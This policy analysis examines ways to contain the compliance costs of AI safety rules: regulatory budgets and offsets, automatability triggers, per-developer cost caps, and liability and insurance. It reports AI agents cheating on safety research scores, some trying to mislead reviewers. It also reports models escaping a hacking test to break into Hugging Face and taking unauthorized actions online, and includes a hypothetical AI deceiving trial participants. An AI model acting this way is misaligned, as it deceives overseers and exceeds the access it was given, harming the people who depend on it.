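| Order and method of counting | Actions that cut costs | New rules that add costs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 order, official method | 538 | 97 | 5.5 to 1 |
| 2017 order, significant actions only | 193 | 97 | 2 to 1 |
| 2017 order, economically significant actions only | 42 | 38 | 1.1 to 1 |
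| 2025 order, official method | 646 | 5 | 129 to 1 |
| 2025 order, only cuts that changed the federal rulebook | 218 | 5 | 43 to 1 |

The official method counts cuts of any size but only significant new rules. When GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2021) compared like with like, the ratio of cuts to new rules under the 2017 order fell to about two to one, which still met the target. The third row comes from *Deregulatory Deceptions* (Coglianese, Sarin and Shapiro, 2020), which covers a slightly shorter period and only the most expensive rules. It also reports that the federal rulebook had 185,984 pages at the end of 2019, about 900 more than in 2016.

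OIRA put the savings from the 2017 order at $198.6 billion. That total includes repeals that opponents were still challenging in court, and the count of cuts includes withdrawn proposals that had never cost anyone anything. Many of the real cuts would have happened without the order. Officials told GAO that eight of the nine cuts it asked about would probably have gone ahead anyway. Brookings' *How has Trump's deregulatory order worked in practice?* found that the Obama administration had already proposed 22 of the first 66 offsets.

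OIRA's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192* reports $211.8 billion in savings from the 2025 order in eight months. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) argues that much of this came from rules that were already defunct. The Department of Homeland Security claimed $47.7 billion from 32 actions. Two of these repealed security standards for chemical plants and closed the accompanying website, but Congress had let that program expire in 2023, so it's unclear what companies were still spending on it.

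The Treasury claimed $128.6 billion in savings, and the Center says none of the Treasury's 118 actions was a formal rule. The Center seems to be wrong, because American Action Forum's *Checking In on Operation Deregulation* (2026) attributes $84 billion of savings in 2025 to a single Treasury rule, which removed nearly all of a duty on companies to report who owns them. If the official total includes that rule, a good part of the Treasury's savings came from cutting a duty that was still in force.

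According to American Action Forum's *The 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026), agencies had saved about $1.1 trillion in fiscal 2026 by early July, and $1.09 trillion of it came from the Environmental Protection Agency's repeal of its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. Annualized at 7 percent, the savings from that repeal are enough to offset $76 billion a year of new costs, so the budget's cap on costs may not constrain the agency for a very long time. Liberal groups object that the administration's savings figures leave out the benefits of the repealed rules, according to The Straits Times' *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline* (2026).

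The budget office can also raise an agency's cap. Homeland Security added $37 billion of costs under the 2017 order, mostly through immigration rules the administration wanted, and still complied because the office gave it a larger allowance.

The clearest effect of both orders was a reduction in new rules. In the 2017 order's first year and a half, the agencies it covered issued 39 major rules, and Brookings found that only two imposed new regulation. One was a standard for walk-in refrigerators that drew little opposition, and the other was exempt from the order as a security measure. In 2025, the number of economically significant rules fell by two-thirds from the year before, although the previous year's total was unusually high because outgoing presidents rush to finish their rules. A president who dislikes regulation would probably have issued fewer rules even without a budget, so the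 orders can't explain the whole decline.

There is some direct evidence that the 2017 order delayed safety rules. Coast Guard officials told GAO that they had set aside 13 projects, including rules on commercial fishing vessels and offshore work, because of Trump's deregulatory orders. But officials at three of the five agencies GAO studied said complying generally hadn't changed their plans. The delay did harm only if those 13 rules would have been worth their cost, which the list alone doesn't show.

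### An AI testing rule that needs an offset

Suppose the Commerce Department requires ten AI developers to run new safety tests, which cost each developer $14 million a year, or $140 million in total. The rule reduces the expected harm from accidents and misuse by $500 million a year. (Nobody can estimate that benefit so precisely, but assume it's right.) The rule makes society $360 million a year better off.

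Under OIRA's method, the rule counts as costing $2 billion ($140 million ÷ 0.07), before a small adjustment for its starting date. Commerce would need ten cuts that together save at least that much. In fiscal 2025, the whole department made nine cuts, and OIRA rounded their total savings to zero.

The value of the trade would depend on what Commerce repealed:

| Choice | Change in yearly cost | Change in yearly benefits | Net gain | Fits the budget? |
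|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue the rule and repeal nothing | +$140m | +$500m | $360m | No |
| Issue it and repeal ten nearly useless rules | $0 | +$450m | $450m | Yes |
| Issue it and repeal ten valuable rules | $0 | −$100m | −$100m | Yes |
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 | Yes |

The budget rules out the first choice, which is worth $360 million a year, but allows the third, which does harm. The Economic Policy Institute's *Executive Order on Reducing Regulation and Controlling Regulatory Costs* made this objection to the 2017 order, saying the order required agencies to judge rules by their costs alone.

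That's a little too strong, because an older order still requires agencies to show that the benefits of each rule or repeal justify its costs. Clark adds that the need for an offset can't be the reason for a repeal. If Commerce followed all of this, it couldn't make the third choice. If it had also run out of useless rules to repeal, it couldn't make the second either, and a testing rule worth $360 million a year couldn't go ahead unless the budget director made an exception.

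The best argument for a budget is that agencies rarely remove old requirements unless forced to. This could matter a lot for AI, because tests go out of date quickly. If Commerce replaced an obsolete test with a new one of equal cost in the same rule, it would generally have nothing to offset, because the offset under Clark's guidance is based on the net cost of related changes. Commerce would then have a good reason to drop an old test whenever it added one, which would counter regulatory ratcheting.

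The accounting could also encourage agencies to give rules expiry dates. OIRA lets an agency count a rule's costs over a limited period instead of forever if it has a specific and credible reason, and a rule that ends automatically after five years ought to qualify. With a five-year expiry, the testing rule would count as about $574 million instead of $2 billion.

The budget's bigger weakness as a defense against open-ended cost growth is that it relies on the agency's forecast. If outside testers double their fees two years after Commerce issues the rule, or start running twice as many tests to protect themselves from blame, developers pay more, but Commerce needs no offset because it hasn't issued a new rule. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a budget would have counted the SEC's low estimate, which left out the auditor's fee.

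### Rules under a new federal AI law

The 2025 order would probably reach most rules that agencies wrote under a new AI law. It doesn't mention AI, but it covers regulations and guidance on any subject that it doesn't exempt. Unlike the 2017 order, it also covers independent agencies such as the SEC, so Congress couldn't avoid the budget by giving the job to one of them. (A Supreme Court decision in June 2026 has since let the president fire the heads of such agencies at will.)

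A new statute wouldn't give an agency much more room in its budget. Clark tells agencies to measure the costs of the first rules under a new statute against conditions before the statute, so even costs that Congress required would count toward the budget. If Congress set a deadline, the agency could issue the rule on time without an offset, but it would have to find one as soon as practicable. The agency might not get this extra time for provisions that the statute didn't require.

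The order applies only to agencies' rules, so a statute that directly required developers to publish a safety framework wouldn't need an offset. The rules that the FRONTIER Act leaves to a Commerce official probably would need one, but Congress could explicitly exempt them, since any conflicting law overrides the order.

AI rules often aim to stop cyberattacks and bioweapons, but Clark allows a national security exemption only if security is the rule's main direct benefit. For a binding rule, OIRA must also agree that the agency has good cause to skip the usual public comment period. Commerce would struggle to show good cause for a testing rule it had debated in public for a year. In practice OIRA may be more generous, since Commerce lists 93 planned or recent actions as exempt, more than any other department, and American Action Forum couldn't tell which exemption some of them fit.

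A developer couldn't count on the budget in any case. The order says it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company couldn't challenge an AI rule just because Commerce had failed to offset it. The next president could also quickly revoke the order, as Biden did with the previous one.

### A cap for each developer

A regulatory budget limits the total cost of an agency's rules, so a single developer could still face very high costs. A law could instead cap what each developer must spend on safety obligations, perhaps as a share of its revenue or of the cost of training its model. It's unclear whether anyone has formally proposed such a cap, or a regulatory budget just for AI rules. Neither California's SB 53 nor the July version of the FRONTIER Act caps compliance costs. SB 1047 capped fines for violations, but that cap didn't limit compliance costs.

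A cap based on revenue would be simple to calculate. At 2 percent, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would have to spend at most $10 million a year, however much its assessors charged. But a startup with no revenue would have a cap of zero, even if its model were very dangerous.

Training cost would follow the size of the model more closely, at least at first. At 5 percent, a $100 million training run would have a cap of $5 million. But the cap would shrink as computing got cheaper. If the same run later cost $25 million, the cap would be $1.25 million. The model would be just as dangerous, so testers would have to do the same work for a quarter of the money.

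Under either cap, companies could also relabel ordinary work as compliance, as they could under a spending floor. A company with a $10 million cap could count $8 million of ordinary debugging as compliance and then tell its assessor that only $2 million was left.

The hardest case is a developer that reaches its cap halfway through testing, just after finding that its model can help design a virus. It would be reckless to let the company stop there and release the model. Lawmakers could ban release until the tests were finished, but the company would lose sales while it waited, so the cap would no longer limit its full cost. They could also have the government pay for the remaining tests. The tests would then be finished without the developer paying more than its cap, but taxpayers would bear the risk of rising prices, and the company would have less reason to look for a cheaper tester.

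## Automatability triggers, which delay a rule until compliance is cheap

A regulatory budget relies on an agency's forecast of what a rule will cost, which can be wrong. An automatability trigger avoids some of this guesswork by delaying a rule until an official finds that an AI tool can do the compliance work below a stated price. O'Keefe and Frazier proposed the idea in January 2026.

O'Keefe and Frazier's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* (2026), a shorter version of their paper, presents the trigger as a trade between people who want AI regulation soon and people who would rather wait. The first group pushes for rules early, partly because it doesn't trust the second group's implied promise to regulate later. A trigger would put that promise into law. A fixed start date could do the same, but AI progress is so hard to predict that the date might be years too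 early or too late.

### The sample clause

The paper's example is a hypothetical law on exporting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The law would fine people who exported weights without permission if training the model took more than $10 million of computing and the model could raise an amateur's chance of successfully engineering a pathogen by 50 percent, or cut the cost by 50 percent, compared with using the internet alone.

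Testing for this ability relies heavily on human experts, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. The law would therefore start one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated system exists that:

- can tell whether the law covers a model;
- wrongly flags at most 1 percent of the models the law doesn't cover, and misses at most 1 percent of those it does;
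- is available to every company under the law on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms, for at most $10,000 per model evaluation;
- produces a summary that a person can easily understand and review.

The numbers are placeholders for legislators to change.

### What the $10,000 limit covers

The limit caps the price of each evaluation. In the formula for compliance cost, it restrains the hours per task and the price per hour but not the number of tasks. A developer that had to evaluate 200 versions of its models could pay $2 million, which is a fifth of the cost of the smallest training run the law covers but only 0.02% of a $10 billion research budget.

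The limit also doesn't cover any costs that arise after the tool flags a model. If a developer expected to earn $50 million by selling the weights abroad and can't get permission, it loses 5,000 times the price of the evaluation. The law is meant to prevent that sale, but the developer still has to plan for the loss.

O'Keefe and Frazier describe a trigger as a guarantee that costs will always stay below the chosen level. Their sample clause doesn't guarantee this, because the Secretary checks the price only once, before the law takes effect. If the vendor later raised its price to $100,000 per evaluation, the law would stay in force and 200 evaluations would cost $20 million.

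Even so, the trigger could protect small developers without exempting them from the law as a coverage threshold does, because the law would apply to them only once a tool had made compliance affordable.

### What an error rate of 1 percent means

Even with error rates of 1 percent, many of the models the tool flags can be false positives if dangerous models are rare. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models and the law covers ten of them. On average, the tool correctly flags 9.9 of the ten. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 990, which is another 9.9, so about half of the flagged models fall outside the law.

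| Covered models among 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 | about 10 | 91% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 99 | 9 | 8% |

Somebody would have to check the flagged models, probably using the expert methods that the tool was supposed to replace. If an expert check cost $500,000, checking 20 flagged models would cost $10 million, on top of $10 million for the 1,000 automated evaluations. The $20 million total is far less than the $500 million it would cost to have experts check every model. But each flagged model would cost $510,000 to evaluate, and the clause doesn't specify who would pay.

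Missed models are a more serious problem. If the tool has a 1 percent chance of missing each of the ten dangerous models, there is almost a 10 percent chance that it will miss at least one.

The Secretary would also struggle to confirm that a tool is this accurate. To be 95 percent confident that it misses no more than 1 percent of dangerous models, the Secretary would have to test it on about 300 of them without a miss. If only ten exist, someone would have to build the rest, which seems too dangerous when the risk is engineered pathogens. The clause requires only the Secretary's reasonable judgment, so weaker evidence might be enough, but the 1 percent limit would then be a much weaker guarantee.

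The tool could itself be dangerous. O'Keefe and Frazier point out that a malicious developer could use its results as a training signal, rewarding a model each time it got better at engineering pathogens. Selling the tool to every company the law covers would make this misuse harder to prevent.

### Work that AI can and can't make cheap

A trigger is useful only for work that AI can do. O'Keefe and Frazier expect that to include testing, reporting, tracking changes in the law, training employees and corresponding with regulators. AI can also do some of the work of making a model safer. For example, developers can train a model to behave well using feedback from another AI system instead of from people.

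Some costs would remain, such as the cost of guarding data centers. Human red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into dangerous behavior, needs people by definition. If a law makes developers wait six months before distributing a model's weights, no AI tool can shorten the wait.

The table shows a hypothetical developer whose compliance costs $10 million a year, of which $6 million is computer work that AI can do.

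| Cost | Now | Computer work 10 times cheaper | Computer work 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer work | $6m | $0.6m | $0.06m |
| Human red-teaming | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| Physical security | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| Sales lost while waiting | $2m | $2m | $2m |
| Total | $10m | $4.6m | $4.06m |

The first tenfold improvement saves $5.4 million, but the second saves only about $0.5 million, because almost all of the remaining cost is for work that AI can't do.

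Ohm (2025), a law professor at Georgetown University, is more optimistic. In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm expects compliance to become so cheap that legislators should treat most regulations as imposing no compliance burden. Ohm's main example is the EU AI Act. Most of its duties involve documenting, summarizing and explaining, and Ohm thinks AI could do at least part of the work for every one of them.

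Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Ohm counts the cost of paperwork and the human judgment and coordination behind it, but not the cost of changes that a law requires in a company's products or behavior. If a law banned facial recognition, the cost to police departments of removing their systems wouldn't count. By the same logic, neither would the cost of retraining an AI model that failed a safety test, which could be far more than the cost of the paperwork.

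Ohm also accepts that AI can't fully automate duties that require people to work together, such as board review or public consultation. In the Commission's study of the AI Act, human oversight made up more than a quarter of the cost of a high-risk system, and that part would remain even if AI made everything else free.

O'Keefe and Frazier expect the remaining costs to be larger than Ohm does. They also care more about timing, since a law that takes effect now has to work with existing tools.

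Some people doubt that AI is reliable enough for compliance work. Ohm replies that if AI makes too many mistakes to do fairly routine paperwork, it needs stricter regulation. That may be a good reason to regulate AI, but it wouldn't make compliance any cheaper.

### Evidence that AI lowers the cost of safety work

AI can already do some safety research very cheaply. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, such as lying under pressure and agreeing with a user who is wrong, in small open models. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one chip, checked the score and tried again.

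For seven of the ten problems, the researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the humans couldn't. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which may have scored well by luck.

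An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, while one person working for eight hours costs $1,200. The $960 excludes the cost of the chips used for training and of the other AI systems that reviewed the literature and checked the agents' work.

Chen and colleagues needed those checks because agents sometimes cheated. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Mostly, an agent resubmitted the same method for another chance at a higher score, but in eight cases it tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the cheating produced a winning method. A compliance tool would need similar monitoring, but a company trying to pass a test would have less reason than these researchers to look for cheating.

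Automation may also reduce the cost of changing a product, which Ohm leaves out. In another experiment, an AI agent spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent's version scored 65 percent on a behavior audit, not far below the 72 percent scored by the released version, which had received Anthropic's full safety training. The audit covered only the ten problems the agent was trying to fix, so the agent's version could still have had others.

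AI does much worse when there is no clear score to improve. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, as judged by experienced researchers. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Guessing would get 50 percent, and another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77 percent. Two other leading models, Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance.

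*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness in AI-written research proposals. It compared more than 90,000 of them with papers that human researchers went on to publish. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the AI's proposals lower, especially on their chance of success.

Judging a research proposal differs from judging a company's safeguards, but both involve predicting whether a plan will work when nobody can look up the answer. The FRONTIER Act would pay licensed assessors to make that kind of judgment. Today's AI tools might already satisfy a trigger for filing incident reports, but these results suggest they wouldn't satisfy one for deciding whether safeguards are adequate.

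### The cost of building a test

Safety tests can be cheap to run. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

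These figures are the cost of running the model being tested, so they vary from one model to another. An earlier fixed-length AISI network test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 but $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The cost doesn't always fall with time. GPT-6.2 Astra cost almost three times as much to run as Opus had for the same amount of text.

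Building the test was much harder. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, and AISI had help from a security company and the government's cybersecurity agency. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so the first time AISI used it. The test is still useful for checking weaker models, but it can't measure how much more the strongest ones could do.

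Other tests take a lot of human work too. Groups of four researchers produced the 92 pairs in TASTE by scoring proposals, discussing their disagreements and scoring the proposals again. Chen and colleagues relied on existing tests and warn that people have to keep adapting such tests as models improve. A new kind of misbehavior may have no test, which leaves an automated researcher with nothing to work on.

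Suppose ten specialists spend five months building a test, each working 160 hours a month at $150 an hour. The test costs $1.2 million to build. Evaluating a model takes 12 attempts at $168 each, or about $2,000. The price the vendor needs to charge depends on how many evaluations it can sell before the test goes out of date:

| Evaluations sold | Building cost per evaluation | Running cost | Price needed to break even |
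|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,200,000 | $2,000 | $1,202,000 |
| 50 | $24,000 | $2,000 | $26,000 |
| 150 | $8,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| 1,000 | $1,200 | $2,000 | $3,200 |

To meet a $10,000 limit, the vendor would have to sell 150 evaluations. If five developers each evaluated ten models a year, selling that many would take three years, and the test might be obsolete long before then. So the trigger might never be met, even though running the test costs only $2,000.

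A government could solve this problem by building the tests itself, as Britain does. Taxpayers would then pay for development, which is the expensive part, and the fee would only have to cover running the tests.

### If the danger arrives before the tool

The most serious objection to a trigger is that it could leave the public unprotected until compliance can be automated. O'Keefe and Frazier reply that an AI system too weak to automate compliance is probably also less dangerous, at least for risks that grow with general ability. They accept that some risks may arrive before automated compliance does, and that legislators would then again have to choose between expensive rules and no rules.

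Hacking may already be one of those risks. A model first completed AISI's test on a small, weakly defended network in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). By December, two models could break into a much better defended network. The best model tested in August was still well behind human researchers at judging safety proposals. AISI switched off the models' safeguards and had no human defenders, so the results don't prove that the public versions could break into a real company's network. But a cybersecurity law that took effect only once a tool could judge safeguards well would probably not have been in force by December.

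Legislators could add a final date, so that the law starts when a tool qualifies or after three years, whichever comes first. Developers would no longer be guaranteed cheap compliance if the tool was late, but the public wouldn't have to wait indefinitely for the law to take effect.

### Who makes the finding

The sample clause doesn't require the Secretary of Commerce to make a decision. O'Keefe and Frazier admit that an administration opposed to regulation could probably delay the finding far longer than legislators intended, and they suggest adding a provision that requires a decision. For example, the Secretary could have to give a reasoned answer within 90 days of any vendor's application.

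O'Keefe and Frazier argue that a trigger encourages companies to build compliance tools because it creates a market for those tools. This should work for independent vendors. But frontier developers are the companies best able to build a tool for testing frontier models, and they could delay the law by not building one. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest some measures that would help, such as subsidized computing, early access to restricted models, and a commitment to buy a tool that doesn't exist yet.

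The Secretary would also have to work out how much a tool cuts costs. O'Keefe and Frazier think this would be difficult to measure, and that each company's savings would be even harder to predict. The sample clause makes this easier by using the price of an existing product, so the Secretary wouldn't have to forecast how fast AI will improve. But that price leaves out the staff time needed to prepare a model for testing and deal with the results. In the first year of Sarbanes-Oxley audits, costs other than the auditor's fee made up most of the total.

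Cost forecasts can also be too high when they ignore improvements in technology. O'Keefe and Frazier cite President Obama's Clean Power Plan, a rule on power plants' carbon emissions, which became much cheaper to meet than officials had first estimated because the cost of renewable energy kept falling.

### If one vendor sets the price

A single qualifying tool would be enough to bring the law into effect. Its vendor could charge $10,000 until the Secretary made the finding, then raise the price once companies had to comply. The requirement of fair and reasonable terms might limit the increase, but only if somebody enforced it after the law took effect.

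O'Keefe and Frazier discuss a related idea, in which companies that properly used an approved tool would face fewer inspections or get the benefit of the doubt in court. To address monopoly pricing, they suggest that regulators could wait until several vendors offer a suitable tool. The same condition would make sense for a trigger, although it would delay the law further.

The price ceiling could also stay in force permanently. If it were too low to cover the cost of new tests, the vendor might keep selling an outdated tool or leave the market. The law could protect developers from an impossible requirement by suspending the duty when no tool was available at the permitted price. But then a vendor could suspend the duty by going out of business, and a large developer could buy the vendor to make that happen. Requiring at least three vendors would make this harder.

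Companies might also want to do the evaluation themselves. O'Keefe and Frazier let legislators decide whether to allow this, since it could make compliance harder for regulators to check. Allowing it would limit what a vendor could charge for its tool, because no company would pay more than it would spend doing the evaluation itself.

### If cheaper checks lead to more of them

When tests become cheaper, regulators may ask for more of them, as assessors who fear blame might. Ohm generally welcomes cheap compliance but warns that it could also produce laws too complicated for people to understand.

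Ohm describes a German copyright case that shows how this can happen. Copyright owners sued LAION, a nonprofit that had compiled a huge list of links to images for training AI models. German law lets owners opt out of some automated copying if they do so in a "machine readable" way. Many people thought this meant a special file written for web-crawling software. A trial court in Hamburg took the view that ordinary terms of service could count too, because language models can now read them. On that view, AI developers have to respect more opt-outs because their own technology has made it possible, even though legislators haven't changed the law.

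One benefit of automation, according to O'Keefe and Frazier, is that the same compliance budget can buy more safety. They also say that cheap compliance shouldn't become an excuse to skip carefully weighing a rule's costs and benefits. But they expect AI to help regulators draft and analyze many more possible rules than human officials could, which would make it easier to keep adding requirements.

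The sample trigger offers little protection against this kind of open-ended cost growth. Once it has fired, a regulator with the power to require more evaluations could do so without any new finding about their cost. A law could apply a separate trigger to each new evaluation, or limit the number required. If each evaluation cost $10,000, a limit of 50 a year would cap a developer's fees at $500,000. Once the limit was reached, the regulator could add an evaluation only by dropping an old one or asking the legislature to raise the limit. Raising it could take too long if a new model turned out to have a dangerous ability that no existing evaluation covered.

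## Liability and insurance as a price on harm

An automatability trigger delays required tests until they are cheap. Liability law could replace required tests by making developers pay for the harm their models cause. A developer able to pay for that harm would then have a reason to stop spending on safety once further spending would cost more than the harm it prevents. But the worst AI catastrophes would cost more than any company or insurer could pay.

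### When a developer would stop

Suppose a model causes an expected $100 million of harm a year, and its developer has to pay for all of it. Each round of safety work costs $10 million and removes 40 percent of the remaining harm.

| Rounds of safety work | Harm the latest round prevents | Expected harm left | Safety spending plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $100m | $100m |
| 1 | $40m | $60m | $70m |
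| 2 | $24m | $36m | $56m |
| 3 | $14.4m | $21.6m | $51.6m |
| 4 | $8.6m | $13.0m | $53.0m |

The developer stops after three rounds, because the fourth would cost $10 million and prevent only $8.6 million of harm. The nuclear regulator's price on radiation dose gives a similar stopping rule, but here the developer makes the estimates and loses money if they're wrong.

The stopping point also adjusts to cost and risk without anyone rewriting a list of tests. If each round cost $20 million, the developer would stop after two. If the model were five times as dangerous, the developer would pay for six rounds at the original price. The total cost has no cap, but an assessor can't raise it by asking for a useless test.

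Liability works as a price on harm only if it is strict, meaning that a company pays for harm even if it was careful. Under negligence, the main route to damages in the United States today, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that courts define care narrowly. After a car crash, they consider whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. A developer that runs the standard tests can therefore avoid damages even if it knows its safeguards are weak. Strict liability already applies to blasting with dynamite and keeping tigers, and Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI the same way.

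### Fixing a price or fixing an amount

Liability puts a price on harm and lets developers decide how much safety work to do, while a testing law requires a fixed amount of work, whatever it costs. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when each approach is better.

If a regulator knew everything, it wouldn't matter whether it set a price on harm or ordered a fixed amount of safety work, because the right price would lead a firm to do the same amount. The results differ when the regulator misjudges the firm's costs. If tests turn out to be unexpectedly expensive, a firm facing a price runs fewer of them, while a firm ordered to do a fixed amount runs them all and pays more.

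Let *c* be how much more each test costs than the one before, and *b* how much less each test is worth than the one before. Let σ² be the average squared error in the regulator's estimate of what a test costs. Weitzman's result is then approximately:

advantage of a price = σ² × (c − b) ÷ 2c²

A price is better than a fixed amount if *c*, the rate at which the cost of each extra test rises, is larger than *b*, the rate at which its benefit falls. A fixed amount is better if *b* is larger. Suppose the regulator's estimate of the cost of each test is typically wrong by $4 million, and each test costs $2 million more than the last. If each test is worth $1 million less than the last, a price does better by an average of $2 million. If each is worth $8 million less, a fixed number of tests does better by an average of $12 million.

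Weitzman's example of the second case is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price per flight would attract the cheapest planes, but too few might come, so the government should order the number it needs.

Guarding a model's weights may be similar. One theft could be enough for a catastrophe, so a defense that stops most thieves may be worth little. A developer that spends $100 million too much on security wastes $100 million, but one that spends slightly too little could cause far more harm, so a law should probably set the level of security directly. With a chatbot that gives customers wrong prices, each improvement may prevent about as much harm as the last, so charging the developer for the harm should work well.

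If every extra test cut the chance of disaster by the same amount, *b* would be zero and a price would be better than an order, however large the disaster. Liability differs from the fixed price in Weitzman's model because what the developer owes depends on the harm. A developer that could pay for any harm it caused and judged the risk correctly would protect its model weights properly without an order. The case for an order therefore depends mostly on harm the developer can't pay for or doesn't foresee.

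### When the harm exceeds the company

If a model has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. But a developer worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so it expects to pay only $100 million a year. Victims and the public bear the other $900 million.

That developer would spend far too little on safety. A safeguard that costs $200 million a year and halves the chance of catastrophe would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the developer only $50 million. The developer would also gain nothing by reducing the harm from $1 trillion to $200 billion, because either amount would bankrupt it.

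In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes charging developers for near misses. In Weil's hypothetical example, an AI system running a drug trial tricks people into taking part, and the drug injures 100 of them, causing each $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected cost of $2 billion. Divided among the victims, that would give each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

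The $2 billion award covers the full risk only if every use of such a system leads to a near miss that victims can sue over. If only one in ten uses did, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, so the award would have to be $20 billion. Weil recognizes that near misses must be much more common than catastrophes. Punitive damages can deal with harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount if there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, but they probably can't deter the most extreme risks if there are only ten.

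CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes how OpenAI models escaped a hacking test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that models had taken unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Near misses therefore seem fairly common, but many injure nobody who could sue. The intrusion at Hugging Face didn't touch customer data, for example, so a court might award little.

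American law is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts dislike awards many times the compensation. In Weil's example, the award is 200 times the compensation. A legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but the limit on large multiples would be harder to change because it rests partly on the constitutional right to due process, which a statute can't override.

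The award also depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.02 percent and another at 2 percent, the award could be $200 million or $20 billion. Weil replies that every safety policy relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury can learn from how the system failed. This is a fair defense of the method, but a developer would still find it very hard to budget for the award.

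Weil argues that strict liability would cost less than detailed rules for the same reduction in risk, because developers understand their models better than regulators do. It would also reward them for inventing better safeguards, whereas negligence law only requires established ones. One objection is that developers don't receive all the benefits of their models, so charging them for all the harm could stop some worthwhile projects. Weil would deal with this by subsidizing the kinds of AI that benefit other people.

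Liability would leave some gaps even if courts did everything Weil wants. It can't easily reach a foreign developer with no local assets, or a company whose published research pushes its rivals to rush. Developers would still do too little of the safety research that mainly helps other companies.

### Whether insurers can judge the risk

Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance, and more cover for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer that couldn't find an insurer, or raise enough money to cover the risk itself, couldn't release its model. Insured developers would pay for risk every year through their premiums, instead of only after an accident.

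An insurer has better reasons than most assessors to ask for the right amount of safety work. It pays if it misses a danger, unlike an IVO, which the FRONTIER Act would protect from most lawsuits. It may also lose the client to a cheaper rival if it demands pointless tests.

But once an insurer pays for the harm, the developer is rewarded for being careful only if its premium falls. In the earlier table, the third round of safety work costs $10 million and prevents $14.4 million of harm. The developer will pay for that round only if its premium falls by more than $10 million.

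Cyber insurance mostly failed to provide this reward, according to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. They give several reasons:

- Companies kept most attacks secret, so insurers had little data. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums.
- Insurers judged clients' security with questionnaires that missed important technical details. They mostly set premiums by revenue or industry, so better security earned little or no discount.
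- Insurers didn't know which safeguards worked best. Lawyers sometimes kept that information out of incident reports in case it came up in court.
- Many companies use the same software, so one attack could produce more claims than insurers could pay.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to have the same problems, often worse. They think insurers would mainly help developers limit their legal exposure, for example by bringing in lawyers early, without making the models much safer. They prefer laws like California's SB 53, which could produce the missing data.

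Their evidence is strong for ordinary businesses that use AI. Frontier developers may be different, because there are only a few of them and each would need a huge policy. An insurer with $1 billion at stake could afford months of inspection. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times, reports that insurers already often use simulated tests to price specialist AI policies. But inspection would not supply a record of past catastrophes, so the insurer would still have to guess how likely one is.

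### How Price-Anderson caps nuclear liability

The United States has combined compulsory insurance with a cap on liability since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear accidents. After a severe release of radiation, reactor owners must give up most of their legal defenses, which makes their liability nearly strict. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of money for victims:

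- Each site carries $500 million of private insurance.
- If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $166 million per reactor. That adds up to $15.8 billion.

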